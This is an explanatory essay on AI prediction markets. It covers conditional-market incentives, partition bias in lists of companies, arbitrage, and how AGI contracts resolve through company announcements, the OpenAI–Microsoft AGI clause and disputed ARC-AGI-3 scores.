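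Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm had already shown that no scoring rule prevents this if the manager always picks the option that looks best. Chen and colleagues extended the result to any decision rule that can leave some option with no chance of selection. Forecasts for that option are never tested, so two experts who disagree only about it can expect the same payment for the same report. No payment rule can therefore give both a reason to be honest. Dynomight's impossibility theorem, about refundable bets that go ahead only above a certain price, rests on similar reasoning.

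The solution is to choose at random, giving every option some chance. The organiser divides each expert's score by the probability of the option chosen, so a forecast about an option with a 5% chance counts twenty times as much when that option is chosen. Swaying the decision then doesn't change an expert's expected reward, and she does best by forecasting honestly. But the manager must sometimes hire the worse developer, and the most she might have to pay the experts grows without limit as the smallest chance approaches zero. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) offers a cheaper alternative for some cases, in which the manager asks a single expert for a recommendation and doesn't randomise.

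Randomising a decision also separates its effects from what it is evidence of, as in a drug trial. If a coin toss decided whether OpenAI announced AGI, fast progress would be equally common with and without an announcement, and both markets in the disaster example would stand at 25%. Dynomight suggests randomising only occasionally, by rolling a 20-sided die. If it lands on 20, a coin decides and bets on the chosen option stand; otherwise, everyone gets a refund and the decision maker chooses freely. Each option then has only a 2.5% chance of producing a live bet, so unless stakes are larger, an edge of 10 cents is worth a quarter of a cent.

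No authority could randomly assign the condition "OpenAI reaches AGI first", because the outcome depends on research, money and what rivals do. A government could in principle decide smaller matters at random, such as which companies get an early safety inspection, and a market on the results would then measure the effect of inspections.

The nearest substitute may be a natural experiment. For elections, Hanson has suggested bets that stand only if the vote is very close, when the winner is almost a matter of luck. A version for AI might refund everyone unless the first two companies reached the milestone within a month of each other. Which company came first would then be weak evidence about the speed of progress. But a close race might be dangerous if it led both companies to skip safety tests, so the answer wouldn't apply to a race with a clear leader. The condition would also be met much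 less often, so the expected reward for accurate betting would be even smaller.

### Conditional questions about AI

The best-known conditional market on AI is Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome, what will be the reason?*, which lists explanations written by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. In March 2026 the favourite, at 17%, was that something simple "just works", such as training an AI on human data and then rewarding it for being kind. The next two were that making AI safe is easier than Yudkowsky predicts, at 15%, and that people successfully get AI to do the safety research for them, at 13%.

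These figures are shares of the futures in which AGI goes well, not the chance that it will. Someone who put the chance of an okay outcome at 1% could agree with every one of them. A commenter in *Arguably the most important topic*, a discussion of the market, suggested that the real issue might be that the odds compare routes to success and leave out how unlikely success may be.

The definition of the condition also matters. "Okay" means that existing people avoid death and other awful fates, and that the future achieves at least 20% of the value it could have had. Critics in the same discussion pointed out that a flourishing civilisation across hundreds of galaxies might fail that test. A lower threshold would count more modest futures as okay, which could change the leading explanations. The market closes in 2200, so hardly anyone trading today can expect to hold a share to the end, and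 the main reward is selling at a better price.

Manifold's *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible* is a market on who would have built the fatal system. If another AI built that system, the rules assign responsibility to whoever made the last human-designed system in the chain. One version of the page showed Anthropic at 55%, OpenAI at 48% and Google DeepMind at 35%, with ten other options between 15% and 28%. The odds added up to 365%, which is allowed because several answers can resolve Yes.

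Nobody could ever collect winnings from this market, because bets are refunded if humanity survives and every bettor is dead if it doesn't. An ordinary market on human extinction can at least pay people who bet on No if humanity survives. Here, traders' only reasons to bet according to their beliefs are the hope of reselling and an interest in the question. A comment on Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets*, the post in which the market's creator announced it, called markets of this kind "mana-weighted polls" (mana is Manifold's play money). This one had only nine traders, and so many options shared the same odds that few people can have considered each one separately.

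Even a careful poll on this question wouldn't show which company is the most dangerous. Suppose one company has a 50% chance of building the first AGI, ten others have 5% each, and each would carry the same 10% risk of wiping out humanity if it got there first. The leader would account for half of the total extinction risk and each of the others for a twentieth. It would look ten times as dangerous as any other company only because it was ten times as likely to build AGI first. The 55% for Anthropic could likewise reflect its lead. Kendiukhov named Anthropic because he expected it to be the first to have AI improve itself.

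To get from one question to the other takes two more numbers:

P(extinction given that X is first) = P(X is first given extinction) × P(extinction) ÷ P(X is first).

In the hypothetical case, the figure is 10% for both the leader (0.50 × 0.10 ÷ 0.50) and each rival (0.05 × 0.10 ÷ 0.05).

Metaculus's conditional pairs avoid some of these difficulties. Forecasters give two probabilities for the same outcome, one if a stated condition is met and one if it isn't. When the condition resolves, Metaculus annuls the half that no longer applies and later scores the other. Forecasters don't lock up any money, and the half for the more likely branch has a good chance of being scored even when the condition is improbable. Readers also see both probabilities side by side, so they don't have to do the arithmetic that the no-fly-zone market required. But in the disaster example, perfect forecasts would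 still be 34% and 16%, which could lead readers to conclude mistakenly that stopping OpenAI would lower the probability by 18 percentage points.

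## How the list of companies on offer shifts their prices

The writer of a question about which company will build AGI first has to decide which companies to name and which to group under "Other". That choice shouldn't affect the odds on OpenAI, but there is evidence that it can. People tend to start by giving each option they see an equal share, then adjust too little for what they know. So if a question splits one option into several, they give the parts a higher total probability than they would give the whole. Psychologists call this partition dependence.

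### Linked and independent options

On a linked list, exactly one option wins, so the prices should add up to 100%, and when traders raise one option, the rest must come down. Manifold's market on who will be the first to reveal human-level AGI works this way. In April 2025 it had eight options, from OpenAI and Microsoft at 31% to universities and other non-profit researchers at 0.9%, and the prices added up to 100.1%.

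Independent options are separate yes-or-no questions that share a page. Several can come true, or none, so their probabilities can add up to far more or less than 100%. They totaled 365% in the market on who would be responsible for human extinction. The two kinds of list can look identical on a website, and only the rules show whether more than one option can win.

### Does the bias survive trading?

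Traders profit from correcting other people's mistakes, so a market might remove a bias like this. Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues tested this in two experiments and looked for the same pattern in two sets of real markets (*How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, 2013).

In a laboratory experiment, 192 people traded contracts on financial, sports and weather outcomes. The researchers divided the possible values of each outcome into four ranges. They combined the two lowest ranges into a single contract for one group of traders, and the two highest for another group. Each group therefore had three contracts to trade, and each combined range was one contract for one group and two for the other.

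A Journalist's Resource summary with the same title gives an example about the temperature in Münster. Traders with separate contracts put the chance of 20 to 23.9°C at 35.4% and the chance of anything higher at 49.6%, a total of 85%. Traders with one contract for 20°C and above priced it at 70.7%. On average, the separate contracts together cost 26.7 points more than the merged one for financial questions, 22.9 for sports and 14.9 for weather.

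The other experiment lasted several weeks and had 456 players, who bet on the 2006 NBA playoffs and World Cup. Caltech's *Psychology Influences Markets* describes a basketball question in which some players bet on whether the Miami Heat would win 4 to 7 games or 8 to 11, while others had a single range of 4 to 11. The probabilities players stated for separate ranges added up to more than those for merged ranges, by a median of 20 points for basketball and 15 for football. These were the players' own estimates, not market prices.

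The real markets give weaker evidence because nobody assigned different lists to different traders. In 153 markets on economic statistics, run by Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs, prices forecast the numbers adequately but were biased towards equal odds for every range. In data on 6.3 million racehorse starts, bettors overrated long shots more when fewer horses were running. An equal share of the odds is 20% in a field of five and 9% in a field of eleven, so a bias towards equal shares would overstate a long shot's chances more in the smaller field. Other explanations might account for any one of these results, but Sonnemann and colleagues argue that no other single theory accounts for all four.

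Trading probably failed to remove the bias because correcting it was risky. In the laboratory, each group saw only one version of the list, so nobody could buy the merged contract and sell the two separate ones for a guaranteed profit. A trader who thought a range was overpriced had to bet against it and might lose. Everyone in a group also saw the same list, so their errors were in the same direction and didn't cancel out.

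### A weaker effect in a larger sample

The best recent test of this effect measured individual judgements, not market prices. In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) used 603 Americans online to repeat most of a well-known 2003 study by Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich. Half of the participants estimated the chance that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week, which suggests two possibilities, yes or no. The rest estimated the chance that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven. The first group's average estimate was 31.9% and the second's was 26.7%, although both questions described the same event.

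A question about a job applicant produced a larger gap, 59.9% against 47.5%. But the wording made no clear difference to estimates of the chance that IBM would be the day's best-performing stock in the Dow Jones index (19.8% against 18.0%). It also didn't clearly change how many people chose $50 if IBM came top over a guaranteed $10. In the repeat, 21% took that gamble under the two-way wording and 24% under the other, compared with 23% and 11% in 2003.

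Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful, with smaller effects than the original. FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in a replication catalogue, lists the outcome as mixed. The failure to replicate the effect with a gamble is the most worrying result for prediction markets, because traders put money on outcomes instead of stating percentages. But the gamble used the same IBM event as the estimate that failed to replicate, so the failure may be due to the topic rather than the money.

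### Splitting "Other"

A simple formula shows what the bias would do to a list of AI companies. If traders' real belief in an option is *p* and there are *n* options, suppose that its price is

(1 − λ) × *p* + λ × 1/*n*,

where λ (lambda) is the weight that traders give to equal shares. At λ = 0 the list has no effect, and at λ = 1 every option costs the same.

*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, a theory of how people judge probabilities, gives a reason to expect such a mixture. In this theory, people reason as if they had already seen each option happen equally often, and this imaginary evidence counts for less as they gather real evidence. So λ should be small for people who know a lot about the question.

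λ must have been large in the laboratory markets. A range was one of three contracts when merged and two of three when split, so the formula predicts a gap of λ/3. The 14.9-point gap for weather implies a λ of about 45%, and the 26.7-point gap for finance implies 80%. Part of each gap could instead come from traders overpaying a little for every contract, since they would overpay twice for a split range. People who follow AI closely should have a lower λ, so the invented example below uses 20%.

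| Option | Real belief | Price with one "Other" (5 options) | Price with "Other" split (8 options) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 35% | 32% | 30.5% |
| Google | 25% | 24% | 22.5% |
| Anthropic | 20% | 20% | 18.5% |
| xAI | 10% | 12% | 10.5% |
| Everyone else | 10% | 12% | 18% in total |
| Meta | 4% | – | 5.7% |
| Alibaba | 2% | – | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek | 2% | – | 4.1% |
| Any other company | 2% | – | 4.1% |

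The chance that an outsider wins rises from 12% with the first list to 18% with the second, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI. DeepSeek trades at twice the probability people actually assign to it. The favourites lose only 1.5 percentage points each, so someone who looks only at OpenAI would hardly notice the difference.

Nobody seems to have tested for partition dependence in AI markets, so these shifts are a prediction. A test would be easy to run on Manifold, where anyone could post the same question twice with different lists of companies.

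The prices on Manifold's list of eight suggest that the effect there is modest. Under the formula, no option can cost less than λ/*n*. Universities and non-profits were at 0.9%, so λ could be at most 8 × 0.9% = 7.2%. Even at that maximum, splitting "Another specific company", then at 10%, into four options would raise their combined price by less than 2 points. This assumes that traders lean towards equal shares across the whole list. If they do so only among the companies they take seriously, the low price for universities is weak evidence about the bias among those companies.

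The formula also predicts different prices for linked lists and separate questions. "Will xAI be first?" has two answers, so the pull is towards 50%. With a real belief of 10% and a λ of 20%, xAI would be at 18% in its own question, compared with 12% on the list of five. The prices of five such questions, one for each option, would add up to 130%. Since only one company can be first, traders could profit from that total without knowing anything about AI.

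### Arbitrage across a linked list

Arbitrage means making a guaranteed profit from inconsistent prices. Suppose buyers on a linked list are bidding 34, 26, 21, 13 and 12 cents for the five options, a total of $1.06. A trader can then buy No on each of them for 66, 74, 79, 87 and 88 cents, which comes to $3.94. If one option wins and the other four lose, her No shares pay $4, and she makes 6 cents before fees. If Yes on all five costs only 94 cents, she can buy them all and collect $1, but only if the list covers every possibility. Without an "Other" option, an unlisted company could win and leave her with nothing.

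Such trades push the total back towards 100%, but trading costs can keep it from getting all the way there. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) includes these costs in the rule. If trading costs 1 cent per contract, the total for a list of eight companies can be anywhere from 92% to 108% without giving anyone a profitable trade, so longer lists can be further from 100%.

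Arbitrage does not correct partition dependence, however, because the prices in both lists above add up to exactly 100%. A trader who thinks that splitting "Other" has made DeepSeek too expensive cannot make a guaranteed profit, and must bet against DeepSeek and wait.

In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025) examined Polymarket questions that ended between April 2024 and April 2025. In 662 of 1,578 lists of linked questions, the prices at some point totaled far enough from 100% to offer a profit of at least 5 cents on the dollar. The researchers estimate that traders made about $40 million from inconsistent prices, $29 million of it across such lists and the rest from single questions whose Yes and No prices didn't add up to $1.

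Those estimates are probably far too high as a measure of riskless profit. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, found only $291,424 for the same period. Saguillo and colleagues had grouped purchases made up to about an hour apart, and prices can move a lot in an hour, so some of their $29 million may have been ordinary winning bets. Gebele and colleagues counted only cases where someone assembled a complete set of shares within ten minutes or was directly recorded using Polymarket's conversion tool. They also left out single-question trades, because Polymarket shows the same offers under both Yes and No. In a week of data with 308 million messages, they found only 20 mismatches between the two.

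Polymarket's conversion tool turns No shares into Yes shares, but not the reverse. In a list of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, someone who holds No on OpenAI and No on Google will receive $1 if either of those companies wins and $2 if Anthropic wins. That is the same as $1 in cash plus a Yes share on Anthropic, and Polymarket will make the exchange immediately. A trader who buys a cheap set of Yes shares can't convert them, and so has to hold them until the question ends.

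In hours sampled from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues counted 2,098 episodes in which Yes shares were underpriced relative to the rest of the list, and 36 in which No shares were. Competition has reduced the median profit on a conversion from about a dollar in mid-2024 to 8 cents in early 2026.

A set of Yes shares covering every listed company could stay cheap longest in markets on distant AI milestones. Suppose a market on the first company to reach AGI ends in three years, and one Yes share in each listed company costs 97 cents in total. Buying the set returns about 1% a year, which is less than Kalshi has paid on idle cash. A total slightly below 100% may therefore just reflect the wait for the payout.

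To compare companies, readers can divide each price by the total. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (Angelini, 2026) rescales Kalshi's inflation contracts this way because old quotes and spreads cause small inconsistencies. On the list that added up to $1.06, a company at 34 cents would have a 32% chance. Rescaling can't correct the price of an option that is overpriced because it is listed separately.

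Long shots on Polymarket do seem to be bad buys when the list is long, though the connection with partition dependence is unclear. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, studied 588 million trades and found that shares bought below 10 cents lost 6.3% on average when every contract counted equally. When they grouped contracts into events and weighted each event equally, these shares gained 4.1%. The result reversed because long shots did worse in events with many contracts. That could mean traders overpay for each extra name. But in the racing data the overrating was worse in small fields, and some of Polymarket's events group questions that can all come true. For technology questions, the results depended on how the researchers weighted the purchases.

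### "Best AI model" markets

A monthly market on which company has the best AI model also uses a linked list of companies. In June 2026, traders put Anthropic at about 95%, far higher than any company's odds of announcing AGI, because the outcome depends only on which company is ahead on a particular day.

Polymarket's rules for the 2025 rounds used LMArena's text leaderboard. On LMArena, people enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The company whose model had the highest score at a stated time won. If two companies tied, the one whose name came first in the alphabet won, so Anthropic would beat Google. The leaderboard can also adjust scores for the length and formatting of answers, which can change the order, so the rules have to state which version counts.

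The scores are relative by construction. If model A has a score of *R*ᴬ and model B a score of *R*ᴮ, the expected share of votes for A is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*R*ᴮ − *R*ᴬ)/400)).

Only the difference between the scores matters. If every model improved and all the scores rose by 200 points, the formula would give the same vote shares and the same company would win the bet. The winner's lead can also be small. A model that is 20 points ahead should get about 53% of the votes against its nearest rival, but if no new model is due before the deadline, a bet on its maker could easily trade at 95%.

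The leading company's price can therefore rise when AI progress stalls, because a month without new models protects its lead, and fall when progress speeds up, if a rival releases something better. A company's odds in this market don't show how close its model is to AGI.

Partition dependence can have little effect here. On a list of ten companies, a λ of 20% would cap the price of even a certain winner at 82%, and a price of 95% is possible only if λ is below 6%. Traders can look up the current scores and have at most a few weeks to wait, so they have little reason to default to equal shares. AGI has no such scoreboard, so the list may influence those odds more.

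## What counts as the milestone: announcement, test score or capability

There is no agreed measure of AGI, so a prediction market contract has to use something people can check as a proxy. Most contracts use a company's public statement, a score on a named test, or a list of abilities that one system must demonstrate. These events can happen years apart, and any of them could happen without most people agreeing that AGI had arrived.

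### What the company has to say

Polymarket and Kalshi both list contracts on an AGI announcement, and their titles look interchangeable. The rules of Polymarket's contract on OpenAI for 2026 appear on Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket trades, and those of Kalshi's two contracts appear on Solflare.

| | Polymarket, OpenAI | Kalshi, OpenAI | Kalshi, any company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must make the announcement | OpenAI or "an official representative" | OpenAI | Any public company, or a private one that at least two of the listed news sources cover |
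| What it must say | OpenAI has created an AGI | OpenAI has attained AGI | The company has explicitly "achieved, attained, reached, or developed" AGI |
| Phrases that don't count | None listed | None listed | "AGI-like", "AGI-level", "near-AGI", "toward AGI" |
| Who confirms it | Mainly OpenAI, but also a consensus of credible reporting | OpenAI | The company, US securities filings or any of 19 news outlets |

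Suppose OpenAI's chief scientist says on a podcast, "We've built AGI," and the press office declines to comment. Under Polymarket's rules, he arguably counts as an official representative, and wide news coverage would strengthen the case for Yes. Kalshi's OpenAI contract would be harder to settle because its only source is OpenAI, which has confirmed nothing. His words are explicit enough for the any-company contract, but traders could dispute whether a podcast remark is an official announcement.

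Polymarket's clause on credible reporting makes the outcome depend partly on journalists' choice of words. Astral Codex Ten describes a market where traders bet over $100 million on whether Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, would wear a suit. He appeared in a jacket that most news organisations wouldn't call a suit, and the token holders who settle Polymarket's disputes ruled that it didn't count. Over the following months he kept wearing borderline outfits, and journalists began to call them suits. The token holders, who were supposed to respect both their earlier rulings and the media consensus, switched sides several times before settling on No. "AGI" is much vaguer than "suit", and headline writers have less reason than OpenAI's lawyers to use it carefully.

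None of the three contracts defines AGI. They pay if the company uses the word, whatever the company means by it. This was clearer in an older title, "Will OpenAI claim to have achieved AGI by date?", under which Kalshi registered a contract with its regulator in January 2024, according to the CFTC's *Designated Contract Market Products* (2024). Solflare's title, "When will OpenAI achieve AGI?", leaves out the word "claim".

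Some questions can resolve YES on something weaker than a claim. Manifold's *Will OpenAI hint at [read description] or claim to have AGI* would also resolve YES if OpenAI did something it had otherwise reserved for the arrival of AGI. The creator said he would judge hints subjectively and promised not to trade.

### Splitting the price of an announcement

OpenAI could announce AGI with or without having built it, so the fair price of an announcement contract has two parts:

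P(announced) = P(achieved and announced) + P(announced without being achieved).

Let *a* be the chance that OpenAI achieves AGI by the deadline. Let *h* be the chance that it announces in time if it has achieved AGI, and *f* the chance that it announces if it hasn't. Then

P(announced) = *a* × *h* + (1 − *a*) × *f*.

In an invented example, OpenAI's research goes better than expected between January and June, while its lawyers warn that shareholders could sue over any AGI claim the company can't prove.

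| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that OpenAI achieves AGI in time (*a*) | 20% | 30% |
| Chance that it announces if it has AGI (*h*) | 60% | 30% |
| Chance that it announces if it doesn't (*f*) | 10% | 4% |
| Achieved and announced | 12% | 9% |
| Announced without being achieved | 8% | 2.8% |
| Fair price of the announcement contract | 20 cents | about 12 cents |

AGI has become 1.5 times as likely as before, but the market price has fallen by 8 cents. Anyone who read the price as a forecast of the technology would conclude that progress had slowed.

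Going from the price back to the technology requires estimates of *h* and *f*:

*a* = (price − *f*) ÷ (*h* − *f*).

In June 2026, traders on Polymarket's OpenAI contract were paying 11.5 to 13 cents for Yes. At 13 cents, a trader who thinks OpenAI has a 60% chance of announcing AGI if it achieves it, and a 10% chance if it doesn't, should put the chance of AGI at 6%. If those guesses are 30% and 2% instead, the same price implies 39%. Neither pair of guesses is absurd, so one can infer very little about the technology from the price without knowing how OpenAI decides what to announce.

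Kalshi's any-company rules bar anyone with material non-public information from trading. That would include an employee who has seen a draft press release, so the people who know most about a coming announcement aren't supposed to trade. Traders also have no agreed test for whether AGI has been "achieved". Two traders could expect the same models and press releases from OpenAI and agree on the price, but disagree about how much of it reflects the chance of a true announcement rather than a false one, because one has a stricter idea of AGI.

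### What a declaration was worth to OpenAI

The chances *h* and *f* depend on what a company gains or loses by declaring AGI. For years, a clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft attached legal consequences to the term "AGI". Willison (2026) followed the clause through press reports and OpenAI's posts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license some "pre-AGI technologies" to it. OpenAI later explained that its board would determine when it had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms wouldn't cover such a system. Declaring AGI could therefore have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's most valuable technology, which gave OpenAI a reason to declare it and Microsoft a reason to dispute the declaration. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that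 outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which would have left the two companies a lot of room to disagree about whether a system qualified.

Willison, citing The Information, writes that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft counted AGI as achieved only once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. A press release claiming AGI would have been enough to settle a prediction market contract that required only an announcement, but not to end Microsoft's rights.

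In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft again changed the procedure for declaring AGI. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) published, an independent expert panel would verify any declaration. Until it did, OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft and offer its API (the service through which developers use its models) only on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. But its rights to models and products now ran through 2032 and included models built after AGI, so it had less to lose from a declaration than before.

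The AGI clause disappeared from OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft on 27 April 2026. Under the new terms, OpenAI's revenue-share payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, though it is no longer exclusive. Willison and The Verge both concluded that the clause no longer applied.

The expert panel probably made a true declaration of AGI more likely and a false one less likely. OpenAI could stop sharing revenue if the panel agreed with its declaration, but a premature claim risked a public rejection. Without the clause, OpenAI has neither that reward nor that risk, so the chance that it declares AGI after reaching it (*h*) should fall, and the chance that it declares AGI without reaching it (*f*) should rise. For a contract with a near deadline, *f* matters more. If the chance of AGI by the deadline is 10%, a one-point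 rise in *f* adds 0.9 points to the fair price, while a one-point fall in *h* removes only 0.1.

The prices don't show such a rise. Kalshi's contract on an OpenAI announcement before 2027 stood at 15% on 3 April, and Polymarket's traded at 13 cents or less in June. But the two exchanges have different rules, and by June OpenAI had two months less to make the announcement.

The end of the clause also left some resolution rules outdated. In Manifold's *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?*, traders at one point gave a 24% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI "in the manner legally relevant for its agreement with Microsoft" before any system scored above 95% on a composite of ten kinds of mental ability. GPT-5 scored 58% on that scale. This was close to a market on the second term of the formula, an announcement without the achievement. Since April 2026,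 however, it has been unclear what would count as a legally relevant announcement.

OpenAI's suppliers have their own motives for saying AGI has arrived. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that the bluntest claim about GPT-6 Astra came from Huang, whose company sold OpenAI the chips, while OpenAI's official account avoided the term "AGI".

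### Two scores for one model

A company can't pass a test just by making an announcement, so a test score seems to avoid these problems. But the score depends on how someone runs the test.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the goal and the rules by trying things. The score is based on how many actions the player uses compared with a human baseline. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features.

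A harness is the software around a model that controls which tools it can use and what information it keeps between requests. The standard harness is the same for every company and keeps only the notes a model writes for itself. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

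Astra's score depended more on the harness than on reasoning effort. It scored 96.7% in the OpenAI-style harness with reasoning effort set to "none", and 62.7% in the standard harness with effort at maximum. Both scores are defensible. ARC Prize wants to compare models on equal terms, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. OpenAI replies that its customers use the model with the OpenAI-style settings on. A contract with a 50% threshold resolves Yes under either harness, but one with an 80% threshold needs to specify which harness counts.

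The creator of Manifold's *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* had run into this problem in April 2026, when someone reported scoring about 80% on the public games with a simple harness on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. He worried that counting such results would turn the market into a bet on which lab submitted a harness first. He leaned towards counting only a fairly plain language model, but had not decided and asked traders for suggestions. One replied that nobody could define "scaffolding" (another word for a harness) objectively, and that the official leaderboard should decide. OpenAI led at 32%, with Anthropic at 26%.

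Traders were therefore betting on how the creator would rule as well as on who would win the race. Astra later passed 50% in both harnesses, which made the ruling less important for OpenAI, but it could still have mattered for Anthropic. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Claude Opus 5 cleared every level in a harness built by Nvidia but scored 30.2% without it.

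A contract also has to specify whose report of the score counts. The Next Web reported that OpenAI gave Astra's score as 98.6% in its draft announcement and 99.99% in its live post. For the standard harness, it reported 66% from a post by the test's co-founder, François Chollet, and 62.7% from ARC Prize's table.

### What "human level" meant on the same test

Manifold's *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?* resolves YES if any AI at least equals the human baseline by the end of 2026, as scored by ARC Prize. Traders soon found that the baseline was the second-best human result on each level, not an average person's. Each level's score was also capped at 100%, so an AI had to match a very good player on every level. One trader finished a game in 469 actions, compared with the baseline's 577, but scored 76.6% because he had been slower than the baseline on a couple of levels.

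ARC Prize then changed the baseline to the median player who completed each level and raised the cap to 115%. A trader who had bet heavily on No sold his entire position because the rules had changed, although he still thought No was likely. In May the market stood at 16%.

Four months later, by ARC Prize's count, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize wrote that it had "matched and surpassed human parity" on this measure. Yet ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, and a strict reader could insist that the baseline is 100%. GPT-6.2 reached 100.00% in November, so the outcome of a contract on "human level" with an October deadline could have depended on whether 99.95% was enough.

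"Human level" could also mean a lower standard, the score of the average human tester, which OpenAI estimated at 48% on the public games. Astra's 62.7% in the standard harness probably met that standard, although Astra's score comes from a different set of games.

By mid-November, models from Google and Anthropic had also passed 97%. ARC Prize had said from the start that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, and it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. A contract on the score can therefore pay in full while traders still disagree about the technology.

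### Disputes over earlier scores

Manifold's *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set* concerned the first ARC-AGI test, a set of visual puzzles. Its creator allowed any commercial model but limited the running cost to roughly $10,000. OpenAI's o3 passed 85% before the first deadline, the start of 2025, but at a cost well above the limit. A cheaper run reached 83%. The creator resolved that deadline as No, although o3 had met the condition as the title stated it. One trader regretted "trading too fast before reading the fine print".

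The same argument could arise over Astra. ARC Prize's testing policy allows at most $10,000 for a single run on the games it keeps off the internet, but the run that scored 62.7% cost $26,098 and the one that scored 99.9% cost $18,817. If a contract had adopted that policy as its rule, whoever resolved it would have had to decide whether either score counted.

ARC Prize revised the baseline and cap used to score ARC-AGI-3 after people had started trading in Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?*. The market's rule, which stayed the same, named the official leaderboard as the only source. The creator would have preferred the original scoring, but he accepted the new one because ARC Prize doesn't publish results on its private games, so outsiders couldn't calculate the old scores. The revision added only about half a percentage point to typical scores, so it was unlikely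 to decide this market, but a larger one could have changed the value of everyone's shares.

Who may take the test can matter even more. Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 prize winning score >=50% in 2025?* concerned the winning entry in a competition, not the best score by any AI. It resolved No in December 2025, while traders were still discussing OpenAI's newest commercial models and one trader asked what those models had to do with the market. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams scored 24%. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 had scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, but its score would not have counted in that market.

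### Metaculus's lists of abilities

Metaculus has two long-running questions that try to define the technology itself. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asks for a single system that can do four things:

- pass a fairly easy Turing test, of the kind that would have won the Loebner Prize's silver medal
- solve Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to
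- score at the 75th percentile on the mathematics part of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play

Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the AI commentator Ethan Mollick counted three of the four as done, leaving only the Atari game. But he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the pronouns and GPT-4 with the SAT, and the question requires one system to do everything. The question also limits how many exams can be in the training data, and a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than ten. Someone would also have to run the Atari game under the stated conditions, and no company has much to gain from a good score on a game from 1984. A trader in Manifold's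 *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet on No because of the game and the requirement that one system do everything.

The second question, Barnett's (2020) *When will the first general AI system be devised*, is harder. A Manifold market of the same name reproduces its criteria in full. Each part of the criteria could delay the resolution for a different reason.

| What the system must do | What could delay it |
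|---|---|
| Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges trying to expose it | Someone has to organise the test, and Metaculus has to accept its design |
| Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, from written instructions | The system needs robot hands, however well it reasons |
| Average 90% on a large set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject | One weak subject, or one with faulty answer keys, is enough to fail |
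| Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt | Developers may no longer bother to report results on an old test |

The chance of completing all four parts by a given date can't exceed the chance of completing the least likely one. If each part has an 80% chance, the combined chance is at most 80%, and could be as low as 20% if the failures never overlapped. If the parts were independent, it would be 0.8⁴ = 41%. Better language models would probably help with several parts at once, which would raise the combined chance above 41%, but they may help least with the model car.

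Both questions were still open in the second half of 2026, when Metaculus forecasters' median date for weakly general AI was 3 September 2027. The median had been 17 October 2027 a year earlier and 23 June 2028 in June 2026. Models improved a great deal over that year, so part of the uncertainty is probably about when somebody will run the tests and Metaculus will accept the results. For general AI, the median moved from October 2033 to November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036.

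The general question can also resolve through a shortcut, either a "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system meets the criteria or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts he chooses. The first shortcut makes the question partly a contract on an announcement, although the developers would have to say that their system has the four listed abilities, and calling it AGI wouldn't be enough.

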